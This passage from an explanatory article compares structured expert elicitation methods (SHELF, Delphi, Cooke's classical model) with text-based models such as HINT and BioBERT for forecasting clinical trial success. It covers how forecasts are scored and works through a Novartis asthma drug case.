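# Expert Judgement and Text-Based Models in Forecasting Clinical Trial Outcomes

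## What is forecast in a clinical trial and how forecasts are scored

A clinical trial is a study of a medical treatment in people. Forecasting a trial means putting a probability on its outcome before anyone has seen the result. Drug companies do this to decide which drugs to keep funding, investors do it to value those companies, and researchers have built statistical models that do it from the written records of past trials. A central disagreement is how much expert judgement adds to what such a model can predict from those records.

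### Phases, endpoints and the decision to go on

A drug program is all the work on one drug for one disease, from laboratory studies through successive trials. The trials usually come in three phases, and *Step 3* of the US Food and Drug Administration's public guide to clinical research gives their typical sizes. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to find out how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients for several months to two years. It gives early evidence of whether the drug works but is too small to establish this. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to test whether the drug benefits a defined group of patients.

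Before a trial starts, its designers choose a primary endpoint, the outcome measure on which they will judge it. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public forecasting contest for trial outcomes, distinguishes the endpoint from the result. Five-year survival is an endpoint, and the finding that 85% of patients survived five years is a result. A trial normally meets its endpoint if it finds a statistically significant difference in the drug's favour, one too large to put down easily to chance. The FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* describes primary endpoints as the ones on which a drug must show an effect to win approval. Secondary endpoints rank below them.

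After each phase, the company has to decide whether to pay for the next one, and costs rise steeply from phase to phase. The largest decision usually comes after phase 2. Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, explains that companies usually weight a drug's expected future cash flows by its probability of success (PoS), which company documents often call the probability of technical and regulatory success (pTRS). Suppose a phase 3 trial costs $200 million and an approved drug would be worth $500 million. The trial has an expected gain of $50 million at a PoS of 50%, but an expected loss of $25 million at 35%. An error of fifteen points, which is not large in this industry, would reverse the decision.

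Companies have sometimes mistaken a trial's power for its probability of success. Power is the chance of a significant result *if* the drug works as well as the trial's planners assume. According to *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials*, the drug company GSK used to treat power as its probability of statistical success, until staff noticed that its phase 3 trials had a nominal power of 90% while success rates across the industry were well below that. Power can be much higher than the probability of success. For example, if a drug has an even chance of working as assumed and is otherwise useless, a trial with 90% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.025, or about 46%.

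### Four events that share the name "success"

Published success rates count at least four different events, and a forecast means little until one knows which of them it is about.

The narrowest outcome to forecast is whether a trial meets its primary endpoint. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, followed 104 trials to their results, and 45 (43.3%) met it. The success rate depends on which trials are counted. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, a review from the data company Citeline, count 90 successes among the 254 non-small cell lung cancer trials that companies completed in 2025, or 35.4%. That is a minimum, because the 254 include trials with no clear public result, and the rate among trials with known results could be a good deal higher.

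Completing the trial is much more likely. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that 91.4% of phase 1 trials, 81.1% of phase 2 trials and 84.9% of phase 3 trials ran to completion. A completed trial can still miss its endpoint, and sponsors (the companies or institutions running trials) sometimes stop a trial early because the drug is clearly working.

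Whether a drug moves to the next phase depends partly on the company's decision. A company may drop a drug that met its endpoint because a rival reached the market first. Databases seldom record these decisions directly, so analysts infer them. Wong and colleagues treated a program as terminated if no phase 3 trial had appeared within 540 days of the end of its last phase 2 trial. If a program had phase 1 and phase 3 trials on record but no phase 2 trial, they assumed that the database had missed a successful phase 2. They knew that this assumption is sometimes wrong, since Biogen skipped phase 2 for its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Their method would count a phase 2 success for such a program even though no phase 2 trial took place.

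Approval is the regulator's decision, and it depends on all the earlier stages of development. For 2014 to 2023, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that 47% of programs got through phase 1, 28% through phase 2 and 55% through phase 3, and that regulators eventually approved 92% of those that filed. The product of these rates is the 6.7% chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market.

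The table shows how this affects the "success rate" of phase 2. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecasting contest inside the drug company Novartis and defines success as approval in at least one country. The last row is the average of an algorithm's after-the-fact guesses about which neuroscience trials had succeeded.

| What counts as phase 2 success | Rate | Source |
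|---|---|---|
| The trial finishes | 81.1% | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
| The program enters phase 3 | 58.3% | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
| The program enters phase 3 | 28% | Norstella, 2014–2023 |
| The drug wins approval in the end | 35.1% | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
| The drug wins approval in the end | 11.5% | Siah and colleagues, 1999–2019 |
| An algorithm labels the trial a success | 56.7% | Doane, neuroscience only |

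Even rows that count the same event differ by a factor of two or three, partly because they cover different periods and partly because they use different methods. Wong and colleagues filled in missing phases, which on their own data doubled the estimated chance of getting from phase 1 to approval, from 6.9% to 13.8%. So an expert's forecast of 30% for a drug and a model's forecast of 57% may be compatible, since the expert may be thinking of entry into phase 3, while the model's developers trained it on the algorithm's labels.

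A forecast for one trial also can't be used directly as a forecast for its program, because a program usually includes several trials. Programs in Wong and colleagues' data averaged 2.0 phase 2 trials and 2.8 phase 3 trials, and the FDA expects adequate data from two large controlled trials before a company applies for approval. If each of two phase 3 trials has a 70% chance of meeting its endpoint, the chance that both do is 49% if the results are independent and 70% if the trials always succeed or fail together. Both trials test the same drug, so the true figure lies in between, and a 70% forecast for one trial is consistent with a 55% forecast for its program.

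### Base rates

The simplest forecast for a new trial is the base rate, which is the share of comparable past trials that succeeded. Siah and colleagues report that drug developers typically start with historical approval rates for the disease area and phase, then adjust them in unstructured discussions of the project's particular risks. The base rate is quick to use and nobody on the team can inflate it, but it gives the best and worst drugs in the group the same forecast.

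Deciding which past trials are comparable is hard because success rates vary by disease and over time. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1 at 19.1% in blood diseases and 4.5% in respiratory ones. On Norstella's figures, the phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three-year window, so a forecaster using the old rate would now greatly overestimate the chance of success. IQVIA (2026), another industry data company, found success rates across the industry holding steady, so the fall may have stopped.

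Narrowing the group of trials helps a forecast only up to a point, because eventually too few trials are left. Wong and colleagues found that programs which used biomarkers (measurable biological signs) to select patients reached approval 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the rest. The same breakdown gives heart drugs with biomarkers an 85.7% chance of approval, but that figure is based on seven programs in phase 1 and two in phase 3. That is too few to forecast from, and the researchers themselves warn against reading much into the small groups.

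### The Brier score

Once results are in, the usual way to grade a set of forecasts is the Brier score. Code each outcome as 1 for success and 0 for failure, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, square it, and average over all the trials:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for trial $i$, $o_i$ is its outcome and $N$ is the number of trials. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives four trials 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and suppose the trials given 80% and 30% succeed. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.225. Because of the squaring, confident mistakes are expensive. A 90% forecast for a trial that fails costs 0.81, more than three times the cost of saying 50%. (Siah and colleagues used a related measure, log loss, in the Novartis contest, and it is harsher still on near-certain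 forecasts that turn out wrong.)

Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, because the forecast is always 0.5 away from the outcome. Scoring below 0.25 is a very low bar for skill, since a forecaster can do it without knowing anything about any individual trial. If 43% of trials succeed and a forecaster says 43% every time, the score is 0.43 × 0.57² + 0.57 × 0.43², or about 0.245.

The gap between 0.25 and 0.245 is small because forecasting 50% instead of 43% adds little error. If every trial in a batch receives the same forecast $p$, and a share $f$ of them succeed, the score is $(p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$. The first term is the error from stating the wrong probability, and the second is the error from giving every trial the same one. Here the first term is only 0.07², or about 0.005. Almost all the rest comes from not telling trials likely to succeed from those likely to fail, and a forecaster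 can reduce it only by giving them different probabilities.

A Brier score has to be read against the base rate of the event. In the Novartis data, where the approval rate was 11.5%, always forecasting 11.5% scores 0.102. A score of 0.15 would therefore be worse than this constant forecast for approval, though it would be very good for forecasts of the primary endpoint.

### Calibration and discrimination

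The two parts of the score correspond to two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the trials that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to trials that succeed than to trials that fail. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

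A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to rank trials by their chance of success, and vice versa. If 43% of trials succeed, a forecaster who always says 43% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. The opposite case, good ranking with poor calibration, matters more for experts. The ten invented trials below, four successes and six failures, illustrate it.

| Trial | Outcome | Forecast | Squared gap | Forecast minus 35 points | Squared gap |
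|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 95% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.1600 |
| B | success | 90% | 0.0100 | 55% | 0.2025 |
| C | success | 90% | 0.0100 | 55% | 0.2025 |
| D | failure | 85% | 0.7225 | 50% | 0.2500 |
| E | success | 80% | 0.0400 | 45% | 0.3025 |
| F | failure | 75% | 0.5625 | 40% | 0.1600 |
| G | failure | 70% | 0.4900 | 35% | 0.1225 |
| H | failure | 60% | 0.3600 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| I | failure | 60% | 0.3600 | 25% | 0.0625 |
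| J | failure | 50% | 0.2500 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| **Average** | 40% succeed | 75.5% | **0.281** | 40.5% | **0.155** |

The original forecasts gave the success a higher probability than the failure in 23 of the 24 possible success-failure pairs, for an AUC of 0.96. This ranking is very good, but the probabilities are much too high. They average 75.5% when only 40% of the trials succeed, and their Brier score of 0.281 is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. A company that used these probabilities in the cash-flow calculation above would fund nearly everything.

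Subtracting 35 points from every forecast does not change the order of the trials, so the AUC stays at 0.96, but the Brier score falls to 0.155. This subtraction is a crude form of recalibration. In practice an analyst would not know the right number of points in advance and would fit the correction to a forecaster's past record. Inflation cannot be detected from the AUC, because adding the same amount to every forecast does not change it. The investigators whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed about their own trials had a milder version of the same problem, with an AUC of 0.76 and a Brier score of 0.25.

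### The case for judgement

Expert groups and text-based models are two ways of trying to beat the base rate. The experts come from the program's own team or an independent panel, and they answer questions under a set procedure that turns their beliefs into probabilities. The models forecast a trial from its written description, such as its entry in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, after training on thousands of past trials with known or inferred outcomes. Model forecasts are faster and cheaper, and they don't come from people whose jobs may depend on the drug. The usual argument for using experts is that they know more.

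Doane, who built a text-based predictor while working at Biogen, grants the point. His model cannot directly capture undescribed characteristics of a program, or how well the drug did in its earlier trials, and he thinks experts can easily take both into account. He also complains that current estimates are open to the subjectivity of project teams with a vested interest in success. Both remarks are plausible, and together they show that "experts know more" is not yet an argument for using their numbers. The full argument needs four premises:

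1. Trial outcomes depend on facts about the program that are missing from the text.
2. Experts know those facts.
3. The experts' estimates reflect the facts, undistorted by hope or self-interest.
4. Adding the estimates to a good model makes its forecasts more accurate.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Outcomes might depend mostly on biology that nobody knows until the results are reported, so many facts are missing but no expert has them. Experts might know that an earlier trial went badly and still put the chance of success at 80%. An honest, well-informed estimate can also add nothing if the text already contains the same information indirectly. For example, a company that plans a very large trial has usually seen something encouraging, and a model can infer this from the planned enrolment without seeing the data behind it.

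Requiring undistorted estimates is stricter than necessary. If every team inflated its forecast by 35 points, an analyst could subtract 35 points from each and keep the ranking, as in the table. Inflation does damage when it is uneven and the teams with the weakest drugs inflate their forecasts the most. The ranking is then wrong too, and applying the same correction to every forecast will not fix it.

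## How structured expert judgement produces a probability of success

Most of the work in questioning experts goes into making sure that an estimate reflects what they know, not what they hope. The easy way to get a number is to ask a committee. Someone, often the project leader, suggests 60%, others argue it down a little, and the minutes record 55%. A year later, nobody can say what evidence supported the 55%, or whether half the committee had privately thought 30%.

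Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, call expert questioning structured when its organisers prepare a protocol beforehand and follow it. The protocol specifies who answers, exactly what they estimate, the order of the questions and how to combine the answers. Each expert gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible values and so also shows how unsure the expert is.

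Protocols guard against known errors of judgement. One is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first number they meet. Another is desirability bias, in which people overestimate the chance of an outcome they want, even without an explicit conflict of interest. A project leader who names the first figure can introduce both. Much expert opinion is still collected without a documented procedure. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost. Expert opinion supplied 173 figures across 23 of them, but only four of the appraisals gave specific detail on the method.

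The European Food Safety Authority runs courses in three standard protocols: the Sheffield framework, the Delphi method and Cooke's classical model (Sahlin et al., 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). They differ mostly in how they turn several experts' views into a single distribution.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which dates from 2008, has the experts talk to one another. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the drug company Novartis uses it. The organisers first define a quantity with a single true value for the experts to estimate, such as the average reduction in asthma attacks, compared with placebo, among patients eligible for the phase 3 trials. They then recruit four to eight experts, who declare any interests they have in the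 outcome.

Few doctors or biologists are used to expressing beliefs as probability distributions, so the experts need training. O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, offers an online course that they can take beforehand to save time on the day, and the workshop opens with a practice question. The organisers also send round a dossier that summarises the relevant trials and their weaknesses, so that everybody works from the same evidence. Novartis found the dossier useful for handling senior managers with strong positive opinions, because they can put forward evidence for the experts to consider.

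At the workshop each expert first writes down three judgements in private:

1. a plausible range, outside which the expert would be surprised to find the true value
2. a median, which the true value is equally likely to exceed or fall short of
3. two tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts.

Experts give a range before a best guess because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The facilitator, who runs the meeting and has no say in the estimates, then challenges the range by asking what the expert would think if a large study found a value outside it. An expert who would decide that the range was too narrow, rather than doubt the study, should widen it now.

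Next the facilitator shows everyone's answers, and the experts explain their reasons. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation*, ran such a meeting for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The experts who had given lower estimates of how often the test would detect the disease raised them after a colleague explained how the types of the disease differ.

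The group then has to produce one distribution, though its members may still disagree. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the private judgements and hearing the discussion. The experts settle on the probabilities this observer would give to three statements, for example that the reduction in attacks is below 25%. Software fits a curve to these probabilities, and the experts check whether the curve's implications look right.

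The discussion can introduce its own errors, because a forceful member can sway the group and agreement can make people too sure. Williams and colleagues found that the distributions from their SHELF meeting were usually narrower than those they got by combining the experts' private answers arithmetically, and they could not tell whether the experts had learned something or become overconfident.

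### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method avoids group pressure by having experts answer separately. Each expert then receives an anonymous summary of the group's answers and may revise. The organisers repeat this for several rounds in the hope that the answers converge. Researchers have not settled how much agreement is enough, and studies that elicited single values have used thresholds from 51% to 80%. The European Food Safety Authority's version does not require convergence. It fixes the number of rounds in advance and then combines the final distributions mathematically. In an example of this version described by Soares and colleagues, three melanoma experts estimated how often the cancer would spread in particular ways, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revised once. The analysts then averaged the results.

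The experts don't have to travel for this, and a senior expert has less chance to dominate. But they cannot question each other directly, so a misreading can more easily go uncorrected. In the motor neurone disease meeting, the experts' answers to two questions moved closer to the truth after they discussed which time period the questions covered.

### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke instead tested the experts and gave more weight to those who did well. In his method, the experts answer the real questions along with seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

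Two scores come out of this, which Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out in detail. The first is a calibration score, which applies to ranges the same idea of calibration that applies to probabilities. The three values cut the scale into four bands, and the truth should land in them with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If $s_k$ is the share of $M$ seed questions whose answers actually landed in band $k$, the score is

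$$\text{calibration} = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. It is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten seed questions, it works out as follows.

| True answers in each band, lowest to highest | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
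|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Analysts often treat a calibration score below 0.05 as poor. Ten questions are a weak test, because an expert can score above that even if four of their ten 90% ranges miss the true value, when only about one should.

The second score measures information, and rewards narrow distributions. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible range:

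$$\text{information} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the range that band $k$ covers. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The best and worst calibration scores in a panel typically differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so calibration dominates the product, and narrow ranges add little weight unless they also tend to contain the truth.

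Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in earlier studies did badly on the calibration test, scoring below 0.05, compared with 6.7% of the combined distributions that analysts built from panels. Some of these combinations weighted all experts equally, so much of the benefit comes from having a panel at all.

Researchers dispute whether the weights add anything further. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, and how it performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called the second point the most important one Clemen raised. Weights chosen to fit the seed questions will naturally perform well on those questions.

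Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the performance weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and scored the combined distributions on the remaining 20%. Performance weights had a better overall score in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, since their average calibration score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

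They also compared how far each method's median was from the true value. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as the median of an equally weighted combination of their full distributions. This means the equally weighted combination's errors were only about 13% larger than those of performance weighting. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the experts' full distributions rather than just their medians, and a smaller part came from the weights.

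The 49 studies cover subjects such as volcanoes, invasive fish and food prices after Brexit, and the published list includes no forecasts of drug trial results. Good seed questions may also be hard to find for a new drug. Hanea and Nane say the best ones are predictions from the same field that can be checked soon after the session, which for a drug program could be the results of rival drugs' trials due within weeks. They recommend at least 15 questions, but Bolger and Rowe, cited by Williams and colleagues, calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

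The classical model's weights can be unstable. In Williams and colleagues' own trial, three experts answered ten seed questions and received weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Without the four questions that asked for numbers per 100,000 people instead of percentages, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so the expert with no weight would have had the most. On all ten questions, the classical model's medians were closest to the truth, with a squared error of 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on two scores that judge the whole distribution. The comparison somewhat favours SHELF, because the experts had already answered the same questions once on their own.

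### From a drug's effect to a probability of success

Any of these protocols could ask experts directly for the chance that a trial succeeds. To answer, an expert has to combine how well the drug works, how many patients the trial has and how large an effect counts as significant. Many statisticians prefer to ask only how well the drug works, which is what the experts know about, and to compute the rest. They call the result assurance. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*, a drug company's account of using it, defines it as the success probability averaged over a distribution for the treatment effect:

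$$\text{PoS} = \int \text{power}(\theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the drug's true effect, $f(\theta)$ is the experts' distribution for it, and $\text{power}(\theta)$ is the chance that the trial succeeds if the true effect is $\theta$.

Suppose a trial measures the effect with a standard error of 0.10 and succeeds if its estimate exceeds 0.196, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero. If everyone knew that the true effect was 0.30, the threshold would lie 1.04 standard errors below it and the trial would succeed 85% of the time. The experts are less certain, and give a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.15. The trial's estimate can now miss 0.30 for two reasons, chance in the trial and error in the experts' guess, and the two variances add up:

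$$\text{PoS} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.30 - 0.196}{\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.15^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.577) \approx 72\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Uncertainty lowers the figure because there is more room below 85% than above it. If the drug turns out better than expected, the chance of success can rise by at most 15 points, but if it turns out worse the chance can fall by more than 80.

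A smooth curve around 0.30 leaves out the possibility that the drug has no effect. If the experts give that a 20% chance and keep the same curve for the other 80%, the trial succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.025, or about 58%. The last column below repeats the calculation for a trial with four times as many patients, which halves both the standard error and the threshold.

| What the experts believe about the effect | Planned trial | Four times the patients |
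|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.30 | 85% | over 99% |
| Mean 0.30, standard deviation 0.15 | 72% | 90% |
| The same, plus a 20% chance of no effect | 58% | 72% |

Adding patients raises the probability of success, but it can't remove doubt about the drug itself. In the last row, even an infinitely large trial would succeed only about 79% of the time.

The forecast also depends on the width of the experts' distribution, which is why protocols put so much emphasis on it. If overconfident experts gave a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the forecast would rise from 72% to 82%, even with the same central guess.

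An analyst can also reuse an elicited effect to compute the chance of success for a different trial size or definition of success, without consulting the experts again. But the formula covers only the statistical result, so the analyst still has to allow separately for safety problems and the regulator's decision.

### The Novartis asthma workshop

Novartis tried the whole procedure in July 2019 on fevipiprant, an oral asthma drug. The two most important phase 3 trials had almost finished collecting data, but the experts did not know the results. Holzhauer and colleagues chose this moment because the results could not influence the forecast but would be available soon.

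No phase 2 trial of the drug had measured the primary endpoint of the two trials, the rate of moderate to severe asthma attacks, which is a common problem. One had measured a stand-in, the number of eosinophils (white blood cells involved in asthma) in patients' sputum. Phase 2 trials had measured the main secondary endpoint, FEV1 (the volume of air a patient can force out in one second), but over shorter periods and in patients with milder asthma.

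Five Novartis employees formed the panel. A clinician and a statistician came from the fevipiprant team, and a second clinician, a translational medicine expert and a regulatory specialist came from outside it. They met for four hours with a facilitator and a recorder, who ran the software and took minutes.

The facilitator first asked about attacks, using SHELF's extension method. Statisticians had already used the phase 2 data to calculate a distribution for the drug's effect on eosinophils, centred on a 66% reduction. The dossier also summarised 22 trials of other treatments, showing how reductions in eosinophils and attacks were related. The experts then judged how far fevipiprant would reduce attacks if it cut eosinophils by 65%. They agreed that the impartial observer would give a 30% chance of a reduction below 25%, a 50% chance of one below 35% and a 30% chance of one above 40%. The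 fitted curve had a median of 33% and a 90% interval from 12% to 56%.

The experts gave further medians for eosinophil reductions of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%. A simulation then drew eosinophil effects at random from the phase 2 distribution and, for each one, drew a reduction in attacks from the matching curve. The forecast for attacks therefore included the uncertainty about eosinophils. For FEV1, they estimated the effect directly.

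A drug that prevents more attacks probably also improves breathing more, so the group modelled the two effects as correlated, using SHELF's copula method. This method needs only one more number, the concordance probability, which is the chance that the true effects on the two endpoints are both above or both below the group's medians. A value of 0.5 means that the effects are uncorrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The experts found the question hard, and settled on 0.7 after the facilitator rephrased it and showed them plots of what different values would imply. In the model this corresponds to a correlation of sin(π × (0.7 − 0.5)), or about 0.59. Varying the correlation from 0 to 0.9 changed the odds of success by a factor of up to two.

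Novartis had set a demanding definition of success. The drug had to win approval, and the trials had to show at least 40% fewer attacks and an FEV1 gain of at least 120 millilitres. The statisticians simulated the phase 3 trials many times with effects drawn from the experts' joint distribution. In 10% of the simulations one dose reached statistical significance on both endpoints in both trials, and in 4% the estimates met the company's targets. After multiplying by a 94% chance of no serious safety problem and a 93% chance of approval and market access, the final PoS was 4%, rounded. (Novartis's full method, which *Improving the assessment of the probability of success in late stage drug development* (2021) presents, also brings in industry success rates.)

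The drug failed. Only one comparison of a dose with placebo, in one of the two trials, had a confidence interval that excluded no effect, and it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The confidence intervals almost ruled out Novartis's targets, and the company did not apply for approval in asthma.

A forecast of 4% for a program that failed has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0016. Under a looser definition of success, which required 30% fewer attacks but set no target for FEV1, the same experts' beliefs gave a PoS of 46%. The program would have failed under that definition too, and a forecast of 46% scores 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Most of the apparent accuracy came from the strict targets, especially the one for FEV1.

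A single failure is also weak evidence about any forecaster's accuracy. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance of success would expect failure 60% of the time, and one who gave 4% would expect it 96% of the time, so a failure favours the 4% forecast by only 1.6 to 1. The sizes of the measured effects are more informative. The experts were right to practically rule out reaching the FEV1 target, but they thought a 40% reduction in attacks was reasonably possible, and the trials came close to excluding it.

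This case does not show how much the experts contributed. The phase 2 results for FEV1 were already poor, and among patients with high blood eosinophil counts, the group that mattered most in phase 3, every confidence interval included the no-effect value. A statistician working from those data alone might also have given a low PoS. Holzhauer and colleagues caution against making too much of a single example. They think such an elicitation before phase 3 would have produced a lower PoS than the company assigned at the time, but they note that the workshop took place four years after the company's decision and drew on evidence that had appeared since.

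### The cost in expert time

The Novartis assessment took about two months, although the workshop lasted only four hours. The organisers found a facilitator on 28 May, held the workshop on 12 July and issued the report on 20 July. Statisticians spent much of the time before the workshop assembling the dossier, which they finished only four days beforehand. Holzhauer and colleagues think the experts should have had it earlier, so that they could add missing evidence. Novartis also had to train its first facilitators and recorders in a three-day course.

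Experts struggle to find half a day for a workshop, and Novartis found that they concentrate less well in long online meetings. Collecting their private judgements beforehand shortens the workshop but may make those judgements worse. Williams and colleagues did this because their experts were short of time. The experts later said that they had been helped by the explanations in the group meeting, which came after they had given their private judgements.

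The classical model needs no group meeting, but someone has to write good seed questions and interview the experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi see the time and effort required as one obstacle to using the model, but consider the shortage of analysts who can run and explain it a bigger obstacle (*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, 2019).

This effort is tiny for a single decision about a phase 3 program, where a wrong choice can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. It matters far more when measuring how accurate such forecasts are. Five experts working four hours each spend 20 hours on one trial, so a test on 1,000 trials would take 20,000 hours of expert time, plus the time to prepare the dossiers.

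## How text-based predictors work and how accurate they are

A text-based predictor needs no expert time once trained, so researchers can easily test it on thousands of past trials. However, several published accuracy figures make the models look better than they are. Some models picked up traces of the outcome from the text, and developers compared others with a poor benchmark.

### From a registry entry to a probability

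Each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov has one entry, divided into fields. Wang and colleagues use entry NCT03335839 as a sample question in CT Open. The entry describes a trial of the clot-dissolving drug tPA, in which doctors injected either 10 mg of tPA or a placebo directly into a coronary artery. The endpoint was poor blood flow in the heart muscle, or clot debris lodged further down the artery, within 30 days. Other fields give the title, a short summary, the sponsor, the design, the eligible ages and the locations. Doane's program joins fields like these into one string of text.

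A model needs numbers, and the simplest way to get them is to count words. The method known as TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in the entry and the rarer it is elsewhere:

$$\text{weight} = (\text{count in this entry}) \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If 40,000 of 100,000 entries contain "placebo", each occurrence gets a weight of 0.9. If only 500 contain "embolization", each occurrence gets 5.3. The entry becomes a long list of these weights, which a standard statistical model can use as input. The list doesn't record word order, so an entry in which a drug beat a placebo and one in which the placebo beat the drug can have identical lists.

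BioBERT, the neural network that Doane eventually used, keeps the order. Its developers had already trained it on biomedical text. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list according to the words on both sides. A final layer then condenses the whole entry into one score $z$, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

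A score of 0.4 becomes a forecast of 60%. At first the scores are useless, because the final layer knows nothing about trials. Training corrects this with past trials whose outcome $y$ is on record as 1 or 0. For each one the program computes the log loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

It then changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and goes through the training trials repeatedly. In the tPA trial, the drug did not significantly beat the placebo, so forecasting a 60% chance of success would give a loss of $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92, while forecasting 30% would give 0.36.

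This procedure reinforces any link between wording and outcomes, whether or not the link has a medical reason. Among the most influential words in one of Doane's simpler models, "survival", "cancer" and "ctcae" (a scale for grading the side effects of cancer treatment) lowered the forecast in phase 1. In phase 3, "vaccine" and "pfizer investigational" raised it, which he attributes to the successful COVID-19 vaccines. A company that wants a forecast for an unregistered trial has to write the fields itself, and Doane warns that the writers must not know which words raise the forecast.

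### HINT and its successors

In 2022, Fu and colleagues published HINT (Hierarchical Interaction Network), the best-known early model of this kind. It combined a trial's text with the drug's molecular structure and disease codes, and modelled how the three interact. According to Doane's literature review, its developers used 9,045 trials for training and validation and tested it on 3,420 others. Its AUC was 0.58 in phase 1, 0.65 in phase 2 and 0.72 in phase 3.

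Later developers moved towards treating all trial data as text. LIFTED (2024) converted all the data, including the molecules, into sentences, which raised the phase 1 AUC to 0.65 but left phase 2 at 0.65. CTP-LLM (2024) adapted the language model GPT-3.5 to predict from the protocol whether a drug would move to the next phase, with an AUC of 0.67. *MMCTOP* (Aparício, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each trial's molecule, protocol and disease codes in a standard form that people can check, then processes each with a separate network. It also divides every score $z$ by the same constant, a form of recalibration that pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%.

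These AUCs are hard to compare because each group used its own trials and often its own definition of success. Models that add curated databases of drug and company facts have reached about 0.8. Most studies measure only how well a model ranks trials. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, knew of no study of trial outcomes that reported a Brier score. Doane's thesis does report one and compares it with base rates, so readers can judge how good his model's probabilities are.

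### Doane's neuroscience model

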